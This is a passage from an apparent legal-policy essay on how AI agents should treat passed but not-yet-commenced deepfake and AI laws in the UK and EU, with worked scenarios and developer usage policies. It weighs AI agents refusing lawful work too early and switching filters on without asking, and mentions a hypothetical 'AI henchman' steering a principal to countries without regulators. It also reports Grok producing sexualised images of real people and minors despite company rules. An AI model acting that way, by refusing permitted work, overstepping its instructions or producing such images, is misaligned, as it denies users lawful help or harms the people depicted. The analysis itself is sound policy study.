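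Careful accounts were available. Goudie (2026), in *POWERS*, wrote on 11 May that some provisions had started and some others would follow the next month. The Home Office circular of 29 June referred only to "certain provisions". DWF's guide for police forces to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* emphasised that the Act was not fully in force, but it listed intimate-image abuse under changes "now in force" and later among the areas still awaiting commencement. Both descriptions were partly true, because the ban on nudification tools had started and Schedule 13 had not, but a reader could not have worked that out from the headings.

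News reports made the mistake about section 72 itself. Free Press Journal reported in October that the government had "made it illegal" to adapt a model to create abuse images, and Digital Trends' *AI-generated child abuse images are surging* (2026) described adapting or passing on such a model as "also illegal". Both articles drew on the same Guardian report, though an agent might count them as two sources in agreement. Free Press Journal also quoted a government spokesperson who said that ministers "are going further by banning" the models, which is compatible with a ban that is still to come.

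Powell's summary of the November circular lists section 105 among the sections in force and describes one of the offences as covering pornography that shows sex between family members. Kingsley Napley places that offence in section 106. The Act leaves it to the Scottish Ministers to bring section 105 into force, so "105" is probably a mistake. An agent that copied it would have reported the wrong section as in force.

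### Checks before calling something illegal

These mistakes suggest a procedure for an agent that is about to tell somebody that conduct is a crime.

1. Identify the exact provision, down to the paragraph of a schedule if necessary. "The Act is in force" is not an answer when its sections start on different days.
2. Read the commencement section to find out whether the provision starts automatically or needs regulations, and who makes them for the place where the conduct happens.
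3. Find the regulations and read what they start, and for what purposes. A date in a speech or press release is not enough, as the age checks of July 2019 show.
4. Check how recent the official text is. "Prospective" describes the position when the editors last updated the page. The same pages also carry the notice "no known outstanding effects", which concerns changes the editors have yet to add and does not mean that the provision is in force.
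5. Compare the start date with the date of the conduct, which may be earlier than the date of the conversation.
6. Use law-firm notes and news reports to find the primary sources, not to replace them. Even official guidance can come before the law it explains. The Ministry of Justice published its guidance on the pornography offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 16 October, three weeks before they started.
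7. If the status is still unclear, say so, and check again before any later step that depends on it.

Failing to find regulations in a search is weaker evidence than finding them. For example, an agent that searched only the list of printed documents on 29 June would have missed the regulations for the nudification ban. In December, the agent can give only a qualified answer about section 72. It can state firmly that the images are illegal. It can add that Parliament has passed a specific offence covering the models, that the official text showed the offence as not in force in late August, and that it has found no start date since.

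An agent should refuse a user who wants a model for making child-abuse images, whether or not it obeys bans before they take effect, but its advice to a police officer might differ. Suppose officers searched a flat on 1 August 2026 and found abuse images and a model adapted to make them, and in December one of the officers asks an agent to help draft the charges. The agent can propose charges for the images under the older law. It should not propose a charge of possessing the model under section 46A, because that offence was not in force on the day of the search.

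## Waiting for regulations: chatbot duties and permission to test image models

Section 72 has a complete text but no known start date. Section 248 of the same Act has been in force since 29 April 2026, but it only lets the Secretary of State write new duties for AI services and doesn't itself require companies to do anything. Section 111, in force since 29 June, lets ministers create a defence for organisations that test whether AI models can produce illegal images, but doesn't itself protect any tester. An agent that checked only whether sections 248 and 111 were in force would wrongly conclude that chatbots had new duties and testers had new protection.

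### What ministers may require of AI services

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain internet services to reduce illegal content. Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, describes two kinds of service that the Act covers: search engines and services where users share content with each other, such as social networks. Some AI products fall into one of these groups. For example, a chatbot that searches the live internet can count as a search service. But an image generator or chatbot that relies only on its own model and has no sharing function falls outside the Act, as the Home Office and two other departments explain in their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026).

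Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close this gap by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations. The regulations must aim to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit "priority offences", which are listed serious crimes such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if this is a small part of what it does.

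The regulations could make providers do much of what social networks and search engines must already do, such as assessing the risk of illegal content and acting to reduce it. They could also require providers to report child-abuse material and to pay fees to Ofcom. Ofcom could gain powers to demand information and impose fines. The regulations could apply to foreign services with links to the UK.

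Ministers may also exempt particular kinds of AI service, set thresholds that a service must meet before the duties apply, and treat different kinds of service differently. They can change almost any definition in the Online Safety Act, though not its definition of harm. Section 248 therefore permits very broad regulation, but ministers could use it to regulate only a few large chatbots, or not use it at all.

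Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft before the regulations can take effect. They can reject the draft but cannot amend it.

### Why Parliament left the duties unwritten

The government proposed the power on 2 March 2026. Hanson and Levitt told the opposition that leaving the details to regulations would allow full consultation on the risks. The departments added in their *Delegated powers memorandum* that they did not yet have the evidence to write the duties into the bill, and did not want to wait for another suitable bill once they had it.

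Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, called the proposal "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". According to Parallel Parliament, she told the Lords on 18 March that officials intended to narrow the definition later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She proposed criminal offences instead, including one for supplying a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism. Her amendment defined a chatbot, named the forbidden conduct and set a maximum sentence of five years, so an agent could have learned from the text what it was supposed to obey.

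The Lords approved a set of chatbot offences that day, according to the law firm RPC's briefing *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government resisted them and offered to report on its progress by the end of the year. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron dismissed the offer on 16 April as "process not action", and Hanson replied that the dispute was over which approach would be most effective and enforceable. The offer became section 249, which requires a report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless ministers lay draft regulations before then. It seems ministers could meet this requirement by reporting that they had made little progress.

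Critics also objected to how little control Parliament would have. In Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, said the change amounted to a third of the Online Safety Act. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer complained that ministers very often bring such regulations to Parliament without any assessment of their impact. These objections weaken the legitimacy argument for obeying the chatbot duties early. Parliament voted for all of section 72, including its exceptions, but it has voted only to let ministers propose chatbot duties, which it has yet to see.

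By early December 2026 neither the draft regulations nor the progress report had appeared. Woodhouse's October briefing still included no separate category for AI services in its description of the Act's scope. According to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026), Lisa Nandy, the responsible minister, promised in September a more comprehensive online-safety package within twelve months, which could cover more products and services. This suggests ministers were still deciding whom to regulate.

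### Trying to obey a duty that nobody has written

Suppose a small company in Bristol runs a website that turns written descriptions into pictures. The site does not search the web, and users cannot share pictures on it. In December 2026 the company asks its agent to make the site comply with the coming AI duties.

The agent cannot tell whether the duties will apply. The site is an AI service under section 248, but the regulations might cover only chatbots, exempt image tools or apply only to services with more than a certain number of users. If the agent guesses that the site is covered, it may impose costs on a company that ministers later exempt.

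A supporter of early compliance could answer that the duties are fairly predictable. The departments described the power as "appropriately constrained and predictable", because the new duties would resemble existing ones. The agent could therefore start with the rules for social networks, some of which would transfer well. For instance, a company doesn't need to wait for a regulation to assess the risk that people will misuse its site.

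Others would not. Mondaq reports that Ofcom has strengthened its codes to require technology firms to use hash-matching to detect non-consensual intimate images. Hash-matching compares a picture with digital fingerprints of known images. It helps a social network stop reposts but does little for a generator that makes new pictures. The departments gave a similar reason for wanting the power. They wrote that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks and need more tailored duties. The company also cannot pay Ofcom a fee that Ofcom has no power to charge.

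The agent can still help the company improve its safeguards. But it should call the result a voluntary safety policy, and not tell the company or its customers that the site "complies" with section 248.

A staged rule doesn't solve the problem either. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and its illegal-content duties took effect in March 2025, so an agent might expect to wait a year or two for the AI duties. Even if it forecast the date accurately, it would not know what the site would have to do.

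The criminal offences to which the duties would refer already bind the company's users. If a user asks the Bristol site for a sexual image of a child, the agent can refuse under the Protection of Children Act 1978 without waiting for any regulations. An agent could also have complied early with section 138 in December 2025 and with section 72 after Royal Assent, because it could read who was bound, what they must not do and what defences they had. The AI regulations would add duties for the company, such as assessing risks.

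### Permission to test image models

RPC advised chatbot companies to "vigorously stress test" their safeguards, but a test that produces a child-abuse image may itself be a criminal offence. The 1978 Act has a narrow exception for making an image when necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but a developer checking its own product could not be sure of qualifying. The Home Office wrote in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were either legally blocked from such tests or faced significant legal risk, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed.

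The bill originally let ministers authorise tests only for child-abuse material. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, announced a broader power that would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. This power became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

Under section 111, ministers may make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The testers could investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to produce illegal material, or could be used to produce it. Section 112 lists the offences, which include making indecent images of children, possessing a child-abuse image generator and creating an intimate deepfake of an adult.

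The list does not include section 66I, which bans nudification tools. A tester who only keeps such a tool needs no defence under that section, but one who adapted it or supplied it to another laboratory could not use the testing defence unless ministers added section 66I to the list.

The Act does not name any testers. Before it passed, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child-safety charities would be able to test models, and MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gave the Internet Watch Foundation as an example. The Home Office said ministers could also authorise government officials. Section 111 does not require developers to submit models for testing or give testers the right to inspect them, although MLex described the plan as imposing new obligations on developers.

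Both Houses must approve the regulations, but the *Delegated powers memorandum* explains that Parliament has no vote on who gets an authorisation. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees, and the regulations may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. A tester would therefore need its own authorisation as well as regulations in force. Neither had become public by early December.

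Testing filters for adult deepfakes is easier in the meantime, because the company with the photo editor could use pictures of adults who had consented. There is no such lawful substitute for child-abuse images, because a child's consent would not make them legal.

### A pending ban and a pending permission

Suppose that in December 2026 a child-protection charity in England receives a model that offenders have adapted to produce abuse images. It asks an agent to help with two tasks: storing the model on a secure computer with a record of where it came from, and testing what the model can do by generating images. The charity has no authorisation, and section 72 has not taken effect.

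Keeping the model is not yet a specific offence. An agent would refuse to help if it treated section 72 as binding but ignored the testing defence because ministers had not created it. It would be stricter than the law in December, and possibly stricter than the law Parliament planned, which would let ministers authorise the charity. It would also have to overlook section 72's own defence for preventing or investigating crime, which the charity might be able to use.

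Generating the images is already an offence unless the charity fits the narrow exception in the 1978 Act. An agent that treated section 111 as permission would be relying on a defence that doesn't yet exist. Under the fictive test, a human who knowingly helped could be assisting a crime.

| Policy | Keeping the model | Generating images |
|---|---|---|
| In-force rule | Help | Refuse |
| Obey pending bans, ignore pending permissions | Refuse | Refuse |
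| Give early effect to both | Help if ministers seem likely to authorise the charity | Help on the same condition, and perhaps assist a crime |
| Let a pending permission limit only a pending ban | Help if ministers seem likely to authorise the charity | Refuse |

### Should an agent treat them differently?

The case for obeying bans early but waiting for permissions rests on the harm each mistake could do. If the agent wrongly refuses to help store the model, it delays lawful work, and the charity can do the work itself or find other help. If it wrongly helps to generate abuse images, it may assist a serious crime and produce pictures that harm real children if they leak. Offenders could also claim to be testers, and an official authorisation would give the agent something to check besides their word.

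However, an agent that followed this policy would apply every new restriction at Royal Assent but every exception only after ministers had made regulations and approved the user, a combination no legislature chose. The policy could also hinder the testing that the exception was meant to help. The Home Office wanted ministers to be able to authorise testers quickly because a gap in testing could increase the risk to children. A developer could make models harder to check while believing it was being cautious.

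One could avoid this by giving early effect to permissions as well. A pending defence is evidence that Parliament thinks some testing is worthwhile, and English prosecutors, who must consider the public interest before bringing a charge, might decline to charge a reputable charity. But a low risk of prosecution does not make the conduct lawful, so it would reassure only an AI henchman. A minister also warned the Lords in November 2025 that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament.

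Under the in-force rule, neither a ban nor a permission counts until it takes effect. The charity gets different answers only because existing law forbids one task and not the other. A developer that still wants to obey section 72 early should apply the planned exceptions to that voluntary restriction. Doing so would not break any law, but the exceptions cannot limit the 1978 Act, which is already binding.

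Even this compromise requires guesswork, because ministers have not said how they will choose testers. The agent would have to judge which charities and companies deserved an exception, a decision Parliament gave to the Secretary of State. It could not apply the compromise to the AI duties at all, because neither those duties nor their exemptions have been written.

In December the agent can help the charity store the model securely, report it to the police and prepare to apply for authorisation. It should explain that section 111 is in force only as a power to make regulations, and that it has found no defence the charity could safely rely on to generate images. If regulations are made later, the agent must still check whether ministers have authorised this charity and whether the proposed test meets the conditions of that authorisation.

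## A start date known in advance: the European Union ban on intimate deepfake systems

The British AI duties had no text or start date, but the European Union published its ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes on 24 July 2026, with a start date of 2 December. For just over four months, anyone could read what the ban would require and know when it would apply. If early compliance is right for any pending deepfake law, it should be right for this one.

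### What the ban forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists forbidden practices, such as social scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two more. The first concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second concerns child sexual abuse material.

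A provider, broadly the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if it supplies a general system from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the Regulation's preamble include filtered training data, models trained to refuse, checks on prompts and outputs, and a procedure for acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A general image system falls under the EU ban only if its safeguards are inadequate, whereas under the British ban on nudification tools, safeguards matter only as a defence that the supplier must prove.

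The rule for users is narrower than some reports suggest. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) says the measure would also bar users from intentionally creating such content. But the ban on use applies only to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home therefore probably doesn't break the ban. A regulator could argue that sexually abusing somebody else is not a purely personal activity, but the definition makes no exception for abuse.

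The ban also misses some of the pictures that made deepfakes a political issue in Europe. Soares describes AI images of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, in lingerie. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a Grok picture of Ebba Busch, the Swedish deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so the ban probably covers neither. Soares also quotes a researcher who gives the example of AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of these women may experience as a serious violation. An agent that refuses these requests should not cite the EU ban as the reason.

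The fictive test doesn't work for a ban that applies only to AI systems, so the agent has to ask whether its conduct would put its provider or deployer in breach. One fake that slips through doesn't prove that a provider's safeguards are inadequate, but an agent that produced fakes on request would be strong evidence that they are, since its refusals are among the safeguards the provider needs.

### A large fine and no crime

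The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The AI Act uses the lower figure for small and medium-sized businesses, so an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000.

These are administrative fines. According to Pingen (2025), national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products are lawful, can impose them for breaches of Article 5. The ban itself does not create a criminal offence, but the Regulation allows member states to add penalties "of a criminal nature", and the same conduct may already be a crime under national law.

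An agent that followed only criminal law would therefore ignore the ban. Austria still has no specific offence of creating AI nudes, according to the MEP Elisabeth Dieringer in Heute's *Nacktbild-Apps verboten*. If a company in Vienna asked such an agent to launch an undressing site on 3 December, the agent might find no crime and agree to help, which could expose the company to a fine of millions of euros. An AI henchman might be more cautious, because it would at least consider the fine.

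O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, which doesn't fully solve this problem because the EU ban is product regulation. A developer who wants an agent to obey the ban has to deliberately include regulatory law among the laws the agent follows, at least where the rule protects identifiable people from serious harm. Including all regulatory law would bring back the burden that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid.

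### Four months' notice

The European Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, but the ban applied only from 2 December, 128 days later. Until then, the ban was part of EU law but did not bind any provider or deployer.

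An agent following the in-force rule should look for the date of application. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal website, labels the whole Regulation "In force". On 1 August that label would have been correct for the Regulation, but it would have wrongly suggested that the ban already applied. UA.News made the opposite mistake when it wrote that the ban "came into force" on 2 December, the date it began to apply.

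The case for early compliance is stronger here than anywhere else in the deepfake laws. The agent would not have had to guess the wording, as it would have after the British announcement of December 2025, and the start date did not depend on a minister's signature. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, said that companies had until 2 December to bring their systems into line. A supporter could argue that lawmakers wanted companies to use those months to change their products, so an agent that refused to make intimate deepfakes in October was using the period as intended.

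But even a published EU date can change. The same Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Omnibus entered into force six days before the original date. An agent that had imposed those duties in July because they were about to apply would have been more than 16 months early. The ban's date did not change, but in August an agent could have known only that a change was very unlikely.

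A defender of the in-force rule can again reply that the start date is part of the law. The EU could have applied the ban from 27 July, as it did with some technical provisions in the same Regulation, but it chose December.

As with the British creation offence, the strength of this reply depends on why lawmakers delayed the ban. The preamble does not give a reason. It does give one for a similar delay that ended on the same day, which was meant to let companies that must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way adapt without disrupting the market. If the ban was delayed for the same reason, which fits the Parliament's press release, the delay helps a company whose image editor needs better filters. An undressing site has nothing to adapt, because its whole business is what the ban forbids. Lawmakers could have banned undressing sites at once and given everybody else until December,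 but they set a single date.

The defender's reply therefore rebuts any claim that such a site was already illegal in October. It doesn't show that an agent should have helped the site, since refusing didn't take away any of the time lawmakers meant to give. The harm to the people depicted was reason enough to refuse. For the general image editor, as for the British photo editor, early refusal would have taken away time the company had to improve its safeguards. So even with a fixed text and a known date, early compliance was unnecessary in the site's case and harmful in the editor's.

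### Preparing and refusing

Preparing to comply changes what a company will be able to do when the ban applies, whereas refusing early limits the company before then. The two can look alike in practice because both involve reading the law and building filters months ahead.

The law firm Paul, Weiss advised in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that providers of image, video and audio models should prioritise filtering their training data, classifying prompts and outputs, and moderating content. An agent could have started these preparations the day the EU published the text, without turning away any customers.

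Consent is a harder example. A company in Rotterdam sells software that adult performers use to alter intimate pictures of themselves and their colleagues. Under the preamble, software meant for intimate material should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent from everyone depicted, in line with EU data protection law. In September 2026 the company's agent can design the consent record, test it with a few volunteers and schedule it to start on 2 December. If the agent instead rejects every October job that lacks the new record, a performer whose colleague has agreed by email loses a service because of a requirement that does not yet apply.

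Preparing for the ban can affect customers before it takes effect. A filter usually needs a trial with real users, so the company may switch it on in mid-November to fix mistakes before they become expensive. Some lawful requests will fail during the trial, but the company has chosen this for its own reasons, and the agent may well recommend it. The agent would go too far if it switched the filter on without asking, or told the company that the law required it in November.

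The agent should include older products in this work, because the better reading of the AI Act is that the ban applies to an old product that remains on offer. A company might think a product launched in 2024 is exempt, since the Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available in the EU for the first time. But the rules that give older high-risk systems more time expressly leave Article 5 unaffected, and the Parliament told companies to bring their existing systems into line.

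### The first days of the ban

On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission published a statement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), which describes the ban as prohibiting AI-generated non-consensual content. This is a fair summary for the public but less precise than the Regulation, which restricts the supply and use of AI systems.

The Commission also sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to The Brussels Times (2026), it asked what they had done to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services and to keep users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. The answers could lead to an investigation and a fine, but a request does not establish a breach, as the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt explained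 in *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*.

National regulators oversee most undressing sites. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission also supervises systems embedded in the largest platforms, which would include a chatbot such as Grok on X. Member states have been required to have a regulator since August 2025, according to Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026). UA.News, citing Politico, reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none when the ban began and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* that the necessary bill in Belgium was awaiting a parliamentary vote, with no date set.

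Nine of the ten most visited undressing sites in the EU were still online that day, according to an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator. Lena Schilling, an Austrian MEP who had campaigned for the ban, publicised the analysis in a press release (Grüne, 2026). The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide.

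The researchers gave each site a photorealistic AI-generated picture. No site rejected it, eight began processing it without payment and five returned a nude for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. Because the picture showed no real person, the ban probably does not cover these nudes. But nothing in the results suggests that the sites distinguished the picture from a photograph of a real woman, so the test is good evidence that they lacked safeguards. The test came too early to measure enforcement, since no regulator could have investigated and closed a site within hours. It does show that four months' notice had little effect on businesses built around the banned practice. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue (2026), expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards.

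A law-following agent should obey the ban even where no regulator is in place. The ban applied in Vienna on 2 December just as it did in Paris, and according to The Brussels Times, individuals can also enforce it directly in court. An AI henchman might instead suggest that its principal start in Austria, Belgium or Croatia, where regulators are missing.

### Draft guidelines for a binding ban

The Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to obey the ban for at least five weeks while the guidelines may still change. The AI Act's first bans, which began on 2 February 2025, also took effect before their guidelines were final. The Commission issued draft guidelines two days later and had approved but not yet formally adopted them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines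 on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

Even final guidelines would not bind anyone as the Regulation does. LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Final guidelines do have some legal weight, because the amended AI Act requires member states to take them into account when setting and applying penalties, but a consultation draft probably has none.

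An agent still has good reason to read the draft. It can decline to apply a bill, but since 2 December it has had to act on some interpretation of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The draft is useful evidence of how the Commission, which will enforce the ban against some of the largest companies, understands those words. However, the draft cannot permit anything the Regulation forbids, or ban anything the Regulation clearly does not prohibit.

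Doubtful cases fall in between. If the draft treated a company's type of filter as inadequate, the agent should advise the company to improve it now, because the ban already applies and a fine could follow. If the draft treated the filter as adequate, the company would have some reassurance but no protection, since a national regulator or a court could disagree. In both cases the agent should say that it is relying on a draft and check again after the Commission adopts a final version.

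### A directive addressed to governments

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly. The EU's Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women instead tells governments what result to achieve and leaves them to pass national laws that achieve it. It entered into force in June 2024, and governments have until 14 June 2027 to pass those laws. The directive does not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU criminal law.

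Seck and Klotsonis (2025) write in *How Pornographic Platforms Address Gender-Based Violence Under the DSA* that the directive will soon make non-consensual intimate images a crime across the EU. The obligation for deepfakes is narrower. Article 5 requires countries to punish anyone who intentionally produces or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it publicly accessible online without that person's consent. The conduct must also be likely to cause the person serious harm. Countries must also criminalise threats to do this in order to coerce someone. The maximum sentence must be at least a year in prison.

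This minimum does not cover creating a fake and keeping it, and it probably does not cover sending it to one person. It may also exclude a fake nude that shows no sexual activity. Countries can go further than the directive, and some have. France, for example, made it a crime in 2024 to show a sexual deepfake to even one other person without the consent of the person depicted.

| | AI Act ban | Directive 2024/1385 |
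|---|---|---|
| Who is bound by the EU text | Providers and deployers | Member states |
| Supplying an undressing app | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Making a fake at home and keeping it | Probably not forbidden to the user | No offence required |
| Publishing a fake of a sexual act | Not covered as publication | Offence required, if serious harm is likely |
| Penalty | Administrative fine | Prison, under national law |
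| Key date | 2 December 2026 | 14 June 2027 |

Dieringer complained in Heute that Austria had not drafted its promised law on AI nudes although the directive's deadline was approaching. Her criticism may be fair, but Austria could meet the deadline without making it a crime to create a fake for private use. An agent that relied on such statements to obey the directive early would be enforcing an offence that the directive does not contain.

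### What a directive requires before national law exists

In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), the EU Court of Justice decided what legal effect a directive has before the deadline for implementing it. An environmental association had challenged hazardous waste rules that the Belgian region of Wallonia adopted about a year before a waste directive's deadline, arguing that they conflicted with the directive. The Court held that a country does not have to implement a directive before the deadline, because the time before the deadline is meant for that work. But during that time the country must not adopt measures liable to "seriously compromise" the result that the directive requires. The Court accepted that a country may implement a directive in stages, so a temporary rule that does not fully meet the directive is not necessarily unlawful.

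This duty applies to states, but it could affect an agent that works for one. Suppose the Austrian justice ministry asked its agent in January 2027 to draft a law preventing the publication of sexual deepfakes from becoming a crime before 2030. The agent should warn that the law would probably breach EU law, even though the deadline was still five months away. It would not need to object to a bill that implemented only part of the directive and left the rest for a second bill in the spring.

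For private users the leading case is *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987). Dutch prosecutors charged a café business with stocking carbonated tap water to sell as mineral water. They relied partly on an EU directive on mineral water that the Netherlands had not yet implemented, although the deadline had just passed. The Court held that a directive cannot by itself create or increase anyone's criminal liability. National courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive where they can, but they may not do so to convict someone of an offence that national law does not contain. In *Adeneler* (2006) the Court added that the general duty to interpret national law in this way begins only when the implementation deadline expires.

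Under these cases, a directive doesn't require private people to comply early. A pending text still matters legally in the EU, however, because governments may not undermine it in the meantime. A developer might extend this idea by telling an agent not to help users exploit the delay, for example by publishing as many sexual deepfakes as possible before June. That would be the developer's own policy, because *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* places no such duty on private users.

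*Kolpinghuis* also shows how a staged rule could misapply a directive. The deadline of 14 June 2027 is for governments, and users become criminally liable only when a national law takes effect, which may be earlier or later. An agent that gives the deepfake offence more weight each month might wrongly treat it as binding on that date. If Austria is late, the directive will not make it a crime to publish a deepfake in Vienna on 15 June. An agent advising the woman in the picture should look for an existing Austrian offence, such as harassment, that covers the publication. It should also tell her about any civil claim she could bring over the use of her image without waiting for the new law.

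## What developers already forbid, and what refusing too early costs

The main commercial AI developers' own rules forbid fake nudes of real people, whether or not a ban has taken effect where the user lives. An agent can refuse on the basis of these rules alone, so obeying a pending ban early can change its behaviour only where the rules don't settle a request or the product fails to apply them. In those cases, the benefit of refusing early has to be weighed against the lawful requests the agent would refuse by mistake.

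### Four sets of rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbid "non-consensual intimate content". They also forbid using someone's photorealistic likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about whether it is authentic.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids creating, distributing or threatening to share non-consensual intimate imagery, and extends this to "tools designed to produce it". Under that rule, a coding agent built on Anthropic's model Claude should refuse to build the undressing app from May 2026 regardless of when section 66I takes effect. For Anthropic, the rule on tools matters more than the rule on imagery, because the company wrote in 2025 that Claude did not produce images or video.

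Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery. When it announced that version, Google said it was stating the rule more explicitly without changing what it enforced. The policy dates from December 2024, five months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act and more than a year before the British creation offence took effect.

The rules for Grok now appear under the company name SpaceXSI. Since August, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has forbidden "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a person's image to show them in a sexual context. The clause does not mention consent, but the policy lists it among examples of violating somebody's privacy, so a performer editing her own picture could argue that it does not apply to her.

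The companies differ more on sexual content that harms no real person. Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content altogether, and Google forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification. OpenAI's usage policies contain no general ban on such content for adults. Grok is the most permissive. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Musk has said Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans".

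| Developer | Intimate fakes of real adults | Other sexual content about adults | Wording on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden without consent | No general ban | Company rules are "no substitute for legal requirements" |
| Anthropic | Forbidden without consent, as are tools for making them | Explicit content forbidden | "Applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction" |
| Google | Forbidden without consent | Pornographic content forbidden, with possible exceptions | "Applicable law or regulations" |
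| SpaceXSI | Undressing and sexual depictions forbidden | Some nudity of imaginary adults allowed, according to Musk | "Applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction" |

None of the four policies mentions laws that have passed but are not yet in force. "Applicable law" most naturally means the law that applies on the day, which is the in-force rule. The policies are mainly for users, and a developer could train its model to be stricter. But a user who read them would have no warning that an agent might refuse a request because of an offence that takes effect next spring.

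### When the rules fail in practice

A written rule protects people only if the developer builds it into the product. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* already forbade showing people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had also made images of minors, in apparent violation of the company's ban on sexualising children. A law-following agent could have refused the images of minors under existing law and many of the images of adults under the company's own rule.

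X may have complied early with a deepfake ban that month. In its statement of 14 January, quoted by DW, X announced the limit on editing photographs for all users and a block on generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". TechSpot (2026) reported that the block applied in the United Kingdom, and that X said it was complying with a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes. For images of adults, that offence would not take effect for about another three weeks.

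If TechSpot's account is right, X enforced section 138 early, perhaps without realising it. Kendall had told the Commons that week that making such images was already criminal. X could also have relied on the sharing offence, since Grok's account posted its pictures publicly. But the block covered ordinary swimwear and consensual pictures, so it was broader than the law would be even after 6 February.

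Grok's location-based block also failed to stop some of the images it was meant to prevent. TechSpot relays a report by The Verge that users in Britain could still get Grok to undress real women. Outside the blocked places, the Associated Press used a free account in California to generate pictures of people in bikinis (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A block that depends on local law doesn't protect a woman when the user altering her picture is in a country without such a law. The Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called X's restrictions "not enough", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026).

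### What the rules leave open

Developers already forbid the clear cases, so early compliance mostly affects requests that resemble them. The largest group is requests for consensual pictures. An adult performer may want to edit her own nude photographs, or a couple may want a stylised portrait of themselves. Section 66E forbids neither, but an agent usually cannot tell from a photograph what the people in it have agreed to.

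Suppose a satirical magazine wants a realistic picture of a prime minister in his underpants, as the emperor with no clothes. Anthropic's exception for clearly disclosed parody applies to its rule on impersonation, not to its rule on intimate imagery. Section 66E has no exception for satire either, so the magazine would have to prove it had a reasonable excuse. An agent applying the section in 2025 would have had to decide what counts as a reasonable excuse before any court could.

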